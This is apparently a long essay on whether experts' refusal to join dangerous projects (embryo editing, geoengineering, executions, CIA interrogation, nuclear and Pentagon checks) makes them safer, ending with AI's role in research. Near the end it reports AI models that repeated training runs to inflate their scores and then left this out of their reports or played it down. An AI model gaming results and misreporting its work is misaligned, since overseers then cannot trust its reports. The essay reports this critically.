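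Some people are born with a mutation in CCR5 that can protect them from HIV. He Jiankui's team claimed to have reproduced it in twin embryos, but had made new mutations with unknown effects. The team could have frozen the embryos, made the same edits in laboratory cells and exposed those cells to HIV. It started the pregnancy without doing this test. The twins had little to gain from the edits anyway, because standard sperm washing had already protected them from their father's infection.

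The most serious fault was mosaicism, where different cells in the same embryo carry different edits. Kiran Musunuru, a geneticist, wrote in MIT Technology Review's *We need to know what happened to CRISPR twins Lulu and Nana* (2019) that He Jiankui apparently didn't notice this in his data. But Musunuru doubted that anyone editing embryos could reliably avoid the problem, and scientists cannot check every cell of an embryo without destroying it. So a first-rate team could not have made the twins safely in 2018 either, and the main difference is that it would have known not to try.

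He Jiankui had some ties to established scientists. The manuscript lists Michael Deem, an American biophysicist, as an author, though Deem's lawyer said Deem never agreed to submit it. Craig Mello, a Nobel prizewinner who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, heard about the twins early on. Mark DeWitt, a researcher in California, said he had warned against the project. The norm may have kept these scientists from running the experiment themselves, but none of them is known to have made it public.

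The journals' refusal to publish the paper also hid its errors. MIT Technology Review described a fear that other scientists would secretly repeat them in a country with lax oversight. Musunuru asked how Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist who hoped to edit embryos next, could promise to do better without knowing what had gone wrong.

Even so, others held back for years. In August 2025, nearly seven years after the twins were born, NPR (2025) reported on the first company to announce plans for gene-edited babies. In April 2026, WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* still reported only three known gene-edited children, all from He Jiankui's experiment.

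Scientists' disapproval deserves only part of the credit. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a rider to American spending bills that has effectively banned pregnancies from edited embryos for about a decade. A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years, which must have discouraged imitators. Medical demand is also low, since most couples at risk can test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen American births a year could benefit from editing.

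The people now entering the field vary in their caution. At a meeting in 2025, Max Berry of the company Nucleostream suggested implanting edited embryos abroad and thought this could be done in 12 to 24 months with good funding. Three scientific and industry bodies had just estimated that the safety research alone would take much more than a decade. They also called for a ten-year global ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist, saw "some naiveté" among people at these companies.

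Amato nevertheless advises one of them, Preventive, which has $30 million and whose team includes a co-inventor of an advanced form of CRISPR. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Silicon Valley's race to produce genetically engineered humans*, Preventive's co-founder Lucas Harrington studied under Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's pioneers. Better-qualified people are joining as the taboo weakens, as one would expect if the taboo had been keeping them out.

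None of the companies is known to have started a pregnancy. By April 2026 two had closed, one for lack of money and the other after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics, which said it would work only in the United States and under independent ethics review. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reported that the company was still testing its method in cells that September.

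### Balloons in the stratosphere

Some scientists think fine particles in the stratosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, an idea known as solar geoengineering. At Harvard, Frank Keutsch and David Keith planned a small balloon experiment, SCoPEx, to find out how such particles behave. It would have been the world's first outdoor experiment of its kind, according to Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024), in *Do small outdoor geoengineering experiments require governance?*

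The researchers were very cautious. Harvard set up an independent advisory committee in 2019, and the Keutsch Group promised not to fly even a test balloon without particles unless the committee recommended it. The Swedish Space Corporation was going to launch that balloon from Kiruna in 2021 but pulled out after talking to experts and other interested parties, The Harvard Crimson reported. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* mentions speculation that objections from the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, played a part.

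In late 2023 the researchers told the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) that they intended to suspend the project. Frumkin and Peng reported its official end the following March, ten years after Keutsch and Keith first had the idea.

In 2022 Luke Iseman, an entrepreneur who had worked at the start-up investor Y Combinator, launched two balloons in Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. He had not asked the Mexican government for permission, and the balloons had no instruments to track the gas. His company, Make Sunsets, went on to sell "cooling credits" to people who wanted to offset their carbon emissions. In January 2023 Mexico's government announced that it would ban such experiments, and the company carried on in the United States.

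These balloons are far too small to affect the climate. By comparison, the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo released about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and cooled the world by about half a degree.

Make Sunsets is weak evidence that keeping experts out makes work careless, because Iseman would probably have launched the balloons even if SCoPEx had flown. Harvard's rules bound only the people who had agreed to them, so a team hoping to measure the effects of particles stopped while a company selling credits continued. Jinnah and colleagues, who had served on Harvard's committee, called for standardised or centralised governance of small experiments, which could also cover start-ups.

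Stardust, founded by former scientists from Israel's nuclear programme, has overtaken Make Sunsets as the most important private effort. In October 2025 it announced $60 million of new investment to develop its own reflective particle. Its founders are technically skilled, but a company with a secret product has a reason to play down its risks. Earlier in 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. If such public projects survive the kind of opposition that ended SCoPEx, careful scientists may return before amateurs can do much damage.

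### Executions without doctors

Since the 1980s, American states have carried out most executions by lethal injection, which resembles a medical procedure. The American Medical Association has told doctors since 1980 not to take part, and in 2010 the board that certifies anaesthetists threatened to decertify any who did.

Oklahoma was the first state to adopt lethal injection, in 1977. Its medical association declined to help design a procedure, so a legislator turned to the state medical examiner, Jay Chapman, who later joked that he knew about dead bodies but not how to produce them. Reprieve's *Lethal injection in the modern era* (2024) argues that the promise of a quick and painless death had no basis in evidence or expertise. Reprieve campaigns against the death penalty, but Chapman's own account supports this argument.

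The best-known figures on what followed come from *Gruesome Spectacles* by Sarat, a professor of jurisprudence. He examined American executions from 1890 to 2010 and called one botched if it broke down or departed from the protocol.

| Method | Executions | Botched | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging | 2,721 | 85 | 3.1% |
| Electrocution | 4,374 | 84 | 1.9% |
| Gas | 593 | 32 | 5.4% |
| Lethal injection | 1,054 | 75 | 7.1% |
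| Firing squad | 34 | 0 | 0% |

The absence of doctors alone does not explain the high rate for injections, since doctors did not carry out hangings or electrocutions either. Finding a vein is harder than throwing a switch, so a lack of training matters more for injections, but even a trained team would make some mistakes. Injection protocols also have more steps, which gives staff more chances to depart from them.

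The figures are open to dispute. Conklin calls the comparison with firing squads highly misleading, because it leaves out obvious failures by firing squads and defines a botched injection arbitrarily. The sample is also small. Even if firing squads failed as often as injections, 34 executions in a row without a failure would happen about 8 per cent of the time.

A fairer test would compare injections by skilled doctors with injections by prison staff, but states keep the identities of their execution teams secret. The cases that have become public support different conclusions. In Missouri, a surgeon who had supervised dozens of executions admitted in 2006 that he sometimes mixed up numbers and had given prisoners less anaesthetic than the state intended, and a federal judge barred him from the work. If more doctors had been willing, Missouri might have found a better one. In Oklahoma in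 2014, however, a doctor placed the needle in Clayton Lockett's groin, the drugs leaked into the surrounding tissue, and Lockett took 43 minutes to die.

Drug companies could obstruct executions more directly than doctors. The only American maker of sodium thiopental, the usual anaesthetic, stopped producing it in 2011, after Italy insisted that the company's Italian factory not supply executioners. The European Union restricted exports later that year, and in 2016 Pfizer blocked the use of its products in executions. States responded by switching to other drugs, buying from small pharmacies and passing laws to hide their suppliers' names. Death Penalty News (2022) counted seven botched executions in 19 attempts that year, and described poorly trained prison staff using drugs from unreliable sources.

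Executions fell from 98 in 1999 to 46 in 2010 and 20 in 2016. Two-thirds of that drop came before the drug shortage, as courts handed down fewer death sentences. South Carolina provides better evidence that the boycott mattered. It executed nobody between 2011 and 2024 because officials could not get the drugs, and started again after a new law let them keep the supplier secret.

The national total rose back above 40 in 2025, with more than a third of the executions in Florida. States have also found methods that don't need the drugs. Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad the next year. The companies' refusal seems to have prevented or delayed many executions, but it could not stop a state determined to continue.

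### The CIA's interrogators

The CIA took custody of its first terrorism suspect in 2002, before it had trained anyone to interrogate him. The main public source on who did the work is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). Time reported that intelligence officials and the committee's Republicans strongly disputed the study. Much of the dispute is about whether the interrogations produced useful intelligence, and the evidence on staffing comes largely from the CIA's own emails and internal reviews.

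Behavioral Scientist's *Senate Report Calls CIA Tactics Inhumane and Ineffective* names James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen as the two contract psychologists who devised the CIA's harsh interrogation methods. They had worked at an Air Force school that prepares Americans for capture, but neither had interrogated anyone before or had specialist knowledge of al-Qaeda. They questioned prisoners themselves and also judged whether some of those prisoners could psychologically withstand more. Their company received $81 million, and by 2008 contractors made up 85 per cent of the CIA's detention and interrogation workforce.

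Many of the CIA's own officers were also unsuitable. The agency put a junior officer with no relevant experience in charge of a prison code-named COBALT. In November 2002 a prisoner there, Gul Rahman, died of suspected hypothermia after staff left him partly naked and chained to a concrete floor. That month a CIA lawyer wanted to vet everyone connected with interrogator training. Jose Rodriguez, the head of the CIA's counterterrorism centre, objected that this was "simply not" the lawyer's job.

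The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no sign that the vetting took place. Several of the people involved had histories of violence or abuse, which the CIA nearly always knew about before assigning them. In 2005 the head of another secret prison complained that headquarters was sending problem officers, complete beginners or "whomever seems to be willing and able to deploy".

This looks like adverse selection, and refusal contributed to it. The FBI and the Defense Department limited their involvement because of the methods and the secret prisons, which left the government with fewer expert interrogators. But the CIA also kept experts out. It adopted the psychologists' methods without asking agencies that knew how to interrogate people or reviewing its own earlier finding that such treatment tends to produce false answers. It later rejected the FBI director's requests for access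 to prisoners.

The CIA may have turned to outside contractors for its torture program as much out of haste as because professionals refused on grounds of conscience. National Security Archive's *Torture Report Finally Released* (2014) describes the agency as so unprepared that it accepted what contractors proposed. Former FBI agent Ali Soufan blamed the decision to hire outsiders, according to FRONTLINE's *How the CIA Outsourced Torture*.

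The psychologists' own profession had not clearly told them to stay away either. In 2014 the American Psychological Association called the methods "sickening and morally reprehensible". But it did not ban members from taking part in national-security interrogations until 2015, after an independent review found that some of its officials had worked with the Pentagon to keep its ethics rules loose.

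Outside professionals who had contact with the programme did not always restrain it. Inspectors from the Federal Bureau of Prisons visited COBALT in November 2002, and Rahman died as their visit ended. They said they had never seen prisoners so cut off from light and sound, yet concluded that the staff were not treating anyone inhumanely. CIA medical staff treated at least one prisoner's swelling so that interrogators could keep him standing without sleep. In December a newly trained team of interrogators recommended that independent experts review the whole process, but headquarters apparently did nothing.

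The CIA held at least 119 people and used its harshest approved methods on 39 of them. Hurting a prisoner takes little skill, and there is no sign that a shortage of expert interrogators reduced either number.

### Why the total matters more than the average

If Marshall's adverse-selection argument holds for professions, people who defy a norm will tend to be less careful than those who obey it. They also get less help, since respectable colleagues won't check their work and reputable companies won't supply them. This can make each attempt more dangerous even while the norm reduces total harm.

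Suppose 100 laboratories would each try a risky procedure once if nobody objected. Ninety are careful, with a 1 per cent chance each of a serious accident, and ten are careless, with a 20 per cent chance each. The expected number of accidents is 0.9 + 2 = 2.9. If a norm then leads all the careful laboratories to stay out, the average risk per attempt rises from 2.9 to 20 per cent, but the expected number of accidents falls to 2. Someone who looked only at the risk per attempt would think the norm had made the procedure about seven times more dangerous.

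The norm backfires if careless people take over the abandoned work. Each new careless attempt adds 0.2 expected accidents, so five would bring the total to 3, more than if the norm had never existed. The total would also rise if isolation pushed the risk at each of the ten original laboratories above 29 per cent.

The norm can still reduce harm with far more replacement if the activity does harm even when it goes to plan. Suppose every attempt, careful or careless, does a tenth as much harm as an accident. The total harm is then 12.9 without the norm and 3 with it. Each replacement adds 0.3, so 33 replacements would cancel the benefit.

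How many people replace the experts who refuse depends largely on whether somebody needs the work done. No government or hospital needed embryos edited, so when most scientists declined, most of the editing never happened. The CIA was determined to question its prisoners and could hire almost anyone to do it, so the experts' absence prevented little and may have made the prisoners' treatment worse. Any assessment of refusals should also count the lost benefits. Ending SCoPEx removed a small risk, but it also prevented measurements that might have shown whether a larger project would be dangerous.

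Executions fall between embryo editing and interrogation, because states have prisoners they intend to kill but cannot always get the means to do it. In 1999 they executed 98 people, almost all by injection. At Sarat's average rate, about seven of those executions would have gone wrong, the same number as in 2022, when there were only 19 attempts. The two counts may not use the same definition, and 2022 was an unusually bad year, but if they are roughly right, the failure rate was five times as high in 2022. There were also about 80 fewer deaths that year, which is an improvement to someone who opposes all executions but not to someone who objects only to botched ones.

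## Does care depend on who is hired or on how the work is checked?

Executions may go wrong more often now because the people who carry them out are less competent, or because nobody competent watches them work. A prison could fix the second problem without replacing anyone. Social scientists have argued since the 1980s about how far good organisation can prevent accidents, and individual talent plays little part in either of the two main theories.

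### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will have serious accidents whoever runs them. Their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, which Perrow called complexity, and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in, which he called tight coupling. *Accidents, Normal*, a short statement of the theory, contrasts these technologies with an assembly line, where a breakdown has few surprising effects elsewhere.

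Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". In his view, adding safeguards may not help, because each one makes the system more complex. The Chernobyl disaster, for example, happened during tests of a new safety system.

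The rival theory came from Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley, who studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control. They credited constant training, backups for people and equipment, and a habit of reporting mistakes openly for the safety record. If they are right, ordinary staff can work very safely under managers who put safety first.

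If Perrow is right, a complex and tightly coupled project will have accidents whether or not the best people are screened out. According to high-reliability theory, losing people matters most when they are the ones who trained the others or reported faults.

Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety*, tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. These should have suited the high-reliability theory, since the armed forces had money, strict discipline and strong reasons to fear a mistake. But Sagan found a series of close calls in the archives. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American base at Thule, in Greenland. The bomber was itself a safeguard, since its crew kept watch on the base's early-warning radar so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a communications failure. If it had hit the radar, or the crash had caused a nuclear explosion, commanders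 might have thought a war had begun.

Sagan's summary of the research, *Limits of safety*, gives three reasons why such organisations can't be as safe as they hope. Backups often share a hidden weakness, failures spread fast, and people protect their own interests instead of learning from near misses. These reasons support Perrow, but the high-reliability school can also cite the record, since no accident with an American weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion. Part of the explanation may be that individuals used common sense when the system failed, in which case it does matter who is on duty.

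### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

Nuclear weapons work lost much of its standing in the Air Force after the Cold War, so it is a useful comparison for AI projects that talented people avoid. On 30 August 2007, a B-52 flew from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that nobody on board knew about.

The Air Force was moving cruise missiles between the two bases after removing their warheads. The missiles travelled in racks of six, one rack under each wing. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), staff at Minot decided to replace one rack with another whose parts expired sooner. They changed the movement plan but not the worksheets that crews used every day, so the crews collected a rack that still had its warheads.

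Four groups should have checked the missiles before take-off, but the first did it badly and the other three didn't do it. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but crews had got into the habit of hitching up the trailer before it was finished. They had once marked disarmed missiles with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 they used a single sheet of paper. A crew at Barksdale found the mistake by following the procedure.

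The four checks gave less protection than four unrelated checks would have, because everyone thought the missiles were harmless and could assume that somebody else had looked. This is the hidden shared weakness that Sagan described. If each check missed a live warhead once in 100 times and the misses were unrelated, all four would fail together only once in 100 million times.

The crews were skilled enough to find the warheads but didn't look, and a more gifted crew with the same habits would probably have made the same mistake. Louis Slotin at Los Alamos likewise had the skill to work safely but left out the spacers.

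The habits had decayed over more than a decade. After the flight, and the discovery that the Air Force had mistakenly shipped missile parts to Taiwan, the defence secretary asked the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, led by his predecessor James Schlesinger, to find out why both had happened. In *The Air Force’s Nuclear Mission* (2008), the task force blamed a "dramatic, and unacceptable decline" in the Air Force's commitment to nuclear work. Leaders had given the work to more junior people, split it between organisations with higher priorities, and cut nuclear training almost to nothing. Young missile officers could expect to spend the rest of their careers in space operations, so few gained deep experience with nuclear weapons.

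Other investigators were less alarmed. The US Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008) called nuclear safety and security "sound", though it also found that expertise was fading. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticized Schlesinger's group for drifting from fixing faults into promoting nuclear weapons. The criticism is fair, because the group's instructions included bolstering the credibility of the American deterrent, and people who want a bigger role for nuclear weapons have a reason to blame accidents on lost prestige. But the Blue Ribbon Review agreed with the group that the Air Force had paid less attention to nuclear work since 1991.

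The nuclear mission's low standing probably gave ambitious officers a reason to go elsewhere and led senior people to stop noticing whether anyone did the checks. The second effect explains Minot better. The Defense Science Board noted that inspectors had missed the shortcuts, and that some inspections required a unit to prepare only one aircraft.

### Cheating at Malmstrom

The same board thought that the crews of land-based missiles had stayed "tightly focused" on their work. These crews still signed for each warhead when it changed hands, which the bomber crews had stopped doing. Yet the next big scandal was at a missile base, Malmstrom in Montana.

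In 2013 investigators looking into illegal drugs found answers to a proficiency test on launch officers' phones. By January 2014 the Air Force had taken 34 officers off duty. Air Force Global Strike Command reported that 17 of them had admitted at least knowing about the shared answers and none had told their superiors. *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* (Harper, 2014) reports that by March the scandal involved about half of the launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base.

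Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Malmstrom Cheating Investigation Wraps Up* counted 100 suspects, nine of whom the Air Force cleared. Jacobson (2014), in *ICBM Force Leaders Removed From Command in Cheating Scandal*, reported that 79 had cheated or known about the cheating and kept quiet. The Air Force removed nine commanders, none of whom had taken part, and let the head of the missile wing resign.

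A few officers were clearly part of the problem. Four led the cheating, and three of them were also under investigation for drugs, according to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*. But their conduct doesn't explain why so many others joined in or said nothing. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but officers believed they needed 100 to be promoted. Most could have passed without cheating, since about 96 per cent passed when the Air Force retested the crews still on duty that January.

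Deborah Lee James, the Air Force secretary, spoke of a "climate of fear" among the crews. In such a climate, a test no longer shows commanders what their officers don't know, because admitting it can end a career. Investigators found no similar ring at the other two missile bases, although all three take officers from the same training course. This also suggests that management at Malmstrom mattered more than recruitment. (Some former launch officers said that cheating had gone on for years, so the other bases may just have hidden it better.)

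Crews at Minot skipped checks that nobody enforced, while commanders at Malmstrom enforced a check so harshly that people cheated on it. The Air Force had responded to Minot by putting its bombers and missiles under one new command and inspecting them more strictly. That was reasonable, but stricter inspection also gives people more reason to hide mistakes.

### Did the reforms help?

The Air Force itself blamed the cheating on low morale and weak management, and promised better leadership training and more modern bases (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2014). In November 2014 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, published two wider reviews of the nuclear forces. Larry Welch, the retired general who had chaired the Defense Science Board's inquiry into Minot, helped lead one of them. The reviews found that crews at the three missile bases had been sharing one set of tools for attaching warheads,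 sending the tools from base to base by courier.

The Air Force began marking the tests as pass or fail, gave missile crews extra pay and added more than a thousand people to its nuclear forces. These reforms came in together, so nobody can separate their effects. But pass-or-fail marking probably did the most to reduce cheating, because an officer who could already score 90 no longer gained anything by cheating.

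It is also hard to tell whether the reforms worked at all. No cheating on the scale of Malmstrom has become public since, but that is weak evidence, because Newstalk KGVO reported that the Air Force might never have found the Malmstrom cheating without the drug investigation. Better pay and more staff did not solve every problem. In 2016 investigators discovered that airmen who guarded missiles in Wyoming had been taking LSD off duty.

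### Cutting the Pentagon's weapons testers

The Pentagon has recently reduced its checks on new weapons. Its Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, reviews whether they work and are safe in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals that included rifles failing in Vietnam, and made it independent of the services that buy the weapons.

On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts to 30. It had 126 at the time, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth called some of the office's work redundant and said it slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected to save $300 million a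 year.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and sometimes had to oversee weapons they didn't understand. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. The number of weapons programmes they oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some of the dropped programmes had finished testing or been cancelled.

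The office also lost standing. Military Times (2026) reported that more junior staff replaced its deputy directors, who had ranked roughly with two-star generals. Schlesinger's group had complained of the same change in the nuclear forces. Testers need enough rank to be heard when they want to delay a weapon that a general supports.

One of the two units that closed had handled emerging technologies, though Hegseth did not single out AI. The shortage probably matters more for AI than for most weapons, because a supplier may replace a model several times a year and each version needs testing. The Pentagon also replaced Claude with several companies' models during this period, which gave its testers more work.

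One argument for the cut is that the Army, Navy and Air Force run most of the tests themselves, and the office mainly gives second opinions. Former officials told Defense One that losing some of those second opinions might not make weapons less safe (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025). Another argument is that soldiers can die if delays leave them without a weapon that works. Hegseth said he wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk".

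GAO found a greater risk of hidden faults, but no case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. Such a case would now be harder for outsiders to spot. Lawmakers complained in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) that the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. By January the testing office had regained some staff, with 45 civilian posts.

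### Cutting the civilian-harm staff

A second group of checkers tried to keep American forces from killing civilians by mistake. The Pentagon set up their programme in 2022 in response to press reports of botched air strikes in Afghanistan and Syria and campaigners' demands for reform, according to Just Security. The staff worked out where civilians were, investigated deaths and sometimes argued against planned strikes.

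In early 2025 Hegseth asked senior commanders whether to shrink or abolish the programme. None of them wanted to abolish it, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program* (2026). Central Command, which directs operations in the Middle East, warned that cuts would increase the risk of hitting the wrong target. The Army's civilian leadership disagreed and called the programme redundant.

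Hegseth never announced a decision. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the programme wound down anyway, as staff left and the Army stopped paying for a database of civilian harm (DoD OIG, 2026). The Intercept (2026) reported that the programme's main research and training centre was working on an AI assistant to speed up assessments at the same time as the cuts.

| Checkers | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
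|---|---|---|
| Weapons testing office (civilian posts) | 126 | 30 |
| Civilian-harm programme, all staff | just under 200 | about 24 |
| Central Command's civilian-harm staff | 16 | 1 |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |

Central Command had said it needed at least nine people, but it had one when the war with Iran began in 2026. On the first day, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 100 children. According to early reports on the investigation, the cause was outdated intelligence.

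The missing staff did the sort of work that finds out when a building has become a school, so they might have prevented the strike. Current and former officials said in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) that the full programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the previous year. But the government had also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and had widened the range of targets, and either change could have raised the number of deaths even with all the checkers in place. Until the Pentagon publishes its investigation, nobody outside can say whether anyone would have checked that building.

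Deaths in Yemen are even harder to attribute. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports the Pentagon's count of civilians killed by its operations in 2025. The count excludes people killed on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific. Most of the deaths in the Yemen campaign came from two strikes in spring 2025, when the programme was only beginning to lose staff.

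### Losing builders and losing checkers

A hypothetical team of 100 builders releases 50 updates a year to a military AI system, and one update in 50 has a dangerous fault. Five checkers together test every update and catch 80 per cent of the faults, so a dangerous fault reaches soldiers about once in five years. If four builders leave, the team releases perhaps 48 updates a year and the risk hardly changes. If four checkers leave instead, and the remaining checker can test only a fifth of the updates, 84 per cent of the dangerous faults get through. One reaches soldiers about every 14 months, more than four times as often.

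The team still releases 50 updates, and probably releases them sooner because it no longer waits for the tests. In the earlier formula for a single project, the chance of success stays the same while the chance of an accident rises. Managers who measure only output may think losing the checkers improved the project.

Conscientious builders also matter, because they make fewer faults and report the ones they notice. If the 96 remaining builders in the example became careless and doubled their rate of faults, twice as many faults would reach soldiers even with all five checkers at work. That is still a smaller increase than losing four checkers would cause, and it would require all 96 builders to change.

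The example leaves out that good checkers also make a project more capable. A tester who finds that a weapon doesn't work makes the army stronger once somebody fixes it. Central Command told Hegseth that the civilian-harm staff had made its strikes more precise, and commanders told the DoD OIG that hitting the wrong target wastes munitions. Cutting checkers may therefore weaken a project eventually, though the damage appears later than the savings.

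Checkers are also slow to replace. Even before the cuts, more than a dozen parts of the Pentagon had struggled to find qualified people for civilian-harm work. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders supported him. Hegseth had not restored the posts by late August. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent nobody when allied governments met at NATO headquarters in September to discuss protecting civilians, although it had helped found the group.

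## Does skilled staff still matter when AI does much of the work?

The Pentagon's main civilian-protection centre was building an AI assistant while it lost most of its staff. Any project that can't hire the people it wants may similarly try to have AI do their work. It can also buy a finished system from a company whose engineers would never have joined the project.

### Buying a finished model

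Libya bought centrifuge parts but lacked the experts to get them working. A general-purpose AI model is much easier to put to use because it arrives working, and a buyer who gets stuck can ask it for help.

This weakens individual refusals. Suppose 1,000 people build a general model and 20 others adapt it for an army. If ten of the 20 refuse, the adaptation suffers, but the army still gets what the 1,000 made. If the army had to build the whole system itself and half its recruits refused, it would lose half the people building it. An engineer at Google who turns down military projects but keeps improving Gemini is still helping the Pentagon, which licenses Gemini. To withhold that work, the engineer has to leave Google or persuade it not to sell to the Pentagon. Even then, the Pentagon can go to a competitor, as it did when it replaced Claude.

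People who refuse to adapt an AI model for an army still withhold skills it needs, because somebody has to connect the model to the army's data, test it and teach officers when not to trust it. But much of that work helps prevent mistakes, so a boycott could leave the army with a powerful model and fewer people who know where it fails.

A purchase can also affect a project's rivals. Suppose that, in the earlier race between public teams with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.7, the follower buys a model that raises its capability to 1.0 while the leader gains nothing. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the same as if the leader had lost 0.3 in a walkout.

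### How much skilled work AI does now

The most detailed figures on how much staff work AI does come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in reporting large gains. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

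In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a broader measure of how much AI research AI does. By this measure, Claude did none of the company's AI research and development entirely on its own in August, but it "led" 26 per cent, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

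According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic got this number by listing about 15,000 tasks from internal records, having Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and having a separate Claude model rate the degree of automation. A human panel might have rated the same tasks differently, so the steep rise is better evidence than the 26 per cent itself.

Staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

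The estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old pace, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

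A doubling in speed suggests that work other than writing code now limits how fast Anthropic can go. If writing code were the whole job, an AI that instantly did 80 per cent of it would have made the company five times as fast. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life".

### Can AI replace a good researcher?

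Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Newer models that had probably come across the human method in training still didn't match it. Models seem to have trouble both thinking of good ideas and carrying them out.

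Both of the original models wrote misleading reports. They had repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would raise their scores. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. The researchers had to check every result. A project that used AI because it lacked experts might have believed the reports.

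In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days and $3,000 worth of model use, plus chips for experiments. Those researchers graded the results, giving one agent 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

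The agents did all the engineering without help, including fixing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on the engineering. But the agents showed poor judgement, dropping their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak tests and finishing with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They did report their disappointing results honestly, unlike the models in Epoch's test.

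Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Stronger models have come out since, but a second run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same way.

Anthropic has had better results where a person defined success in advance. In one experiment, AI agents looked for ways to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

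Anthropic also looked at moments when its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked models to suggest the next step. A Claude judge rated the best model's suggestion above the human's choice 64 per cent of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. So AI may already help mediocre researchers avoid mistakes, but it is a poor replacement for good researchers when they are choosing well.

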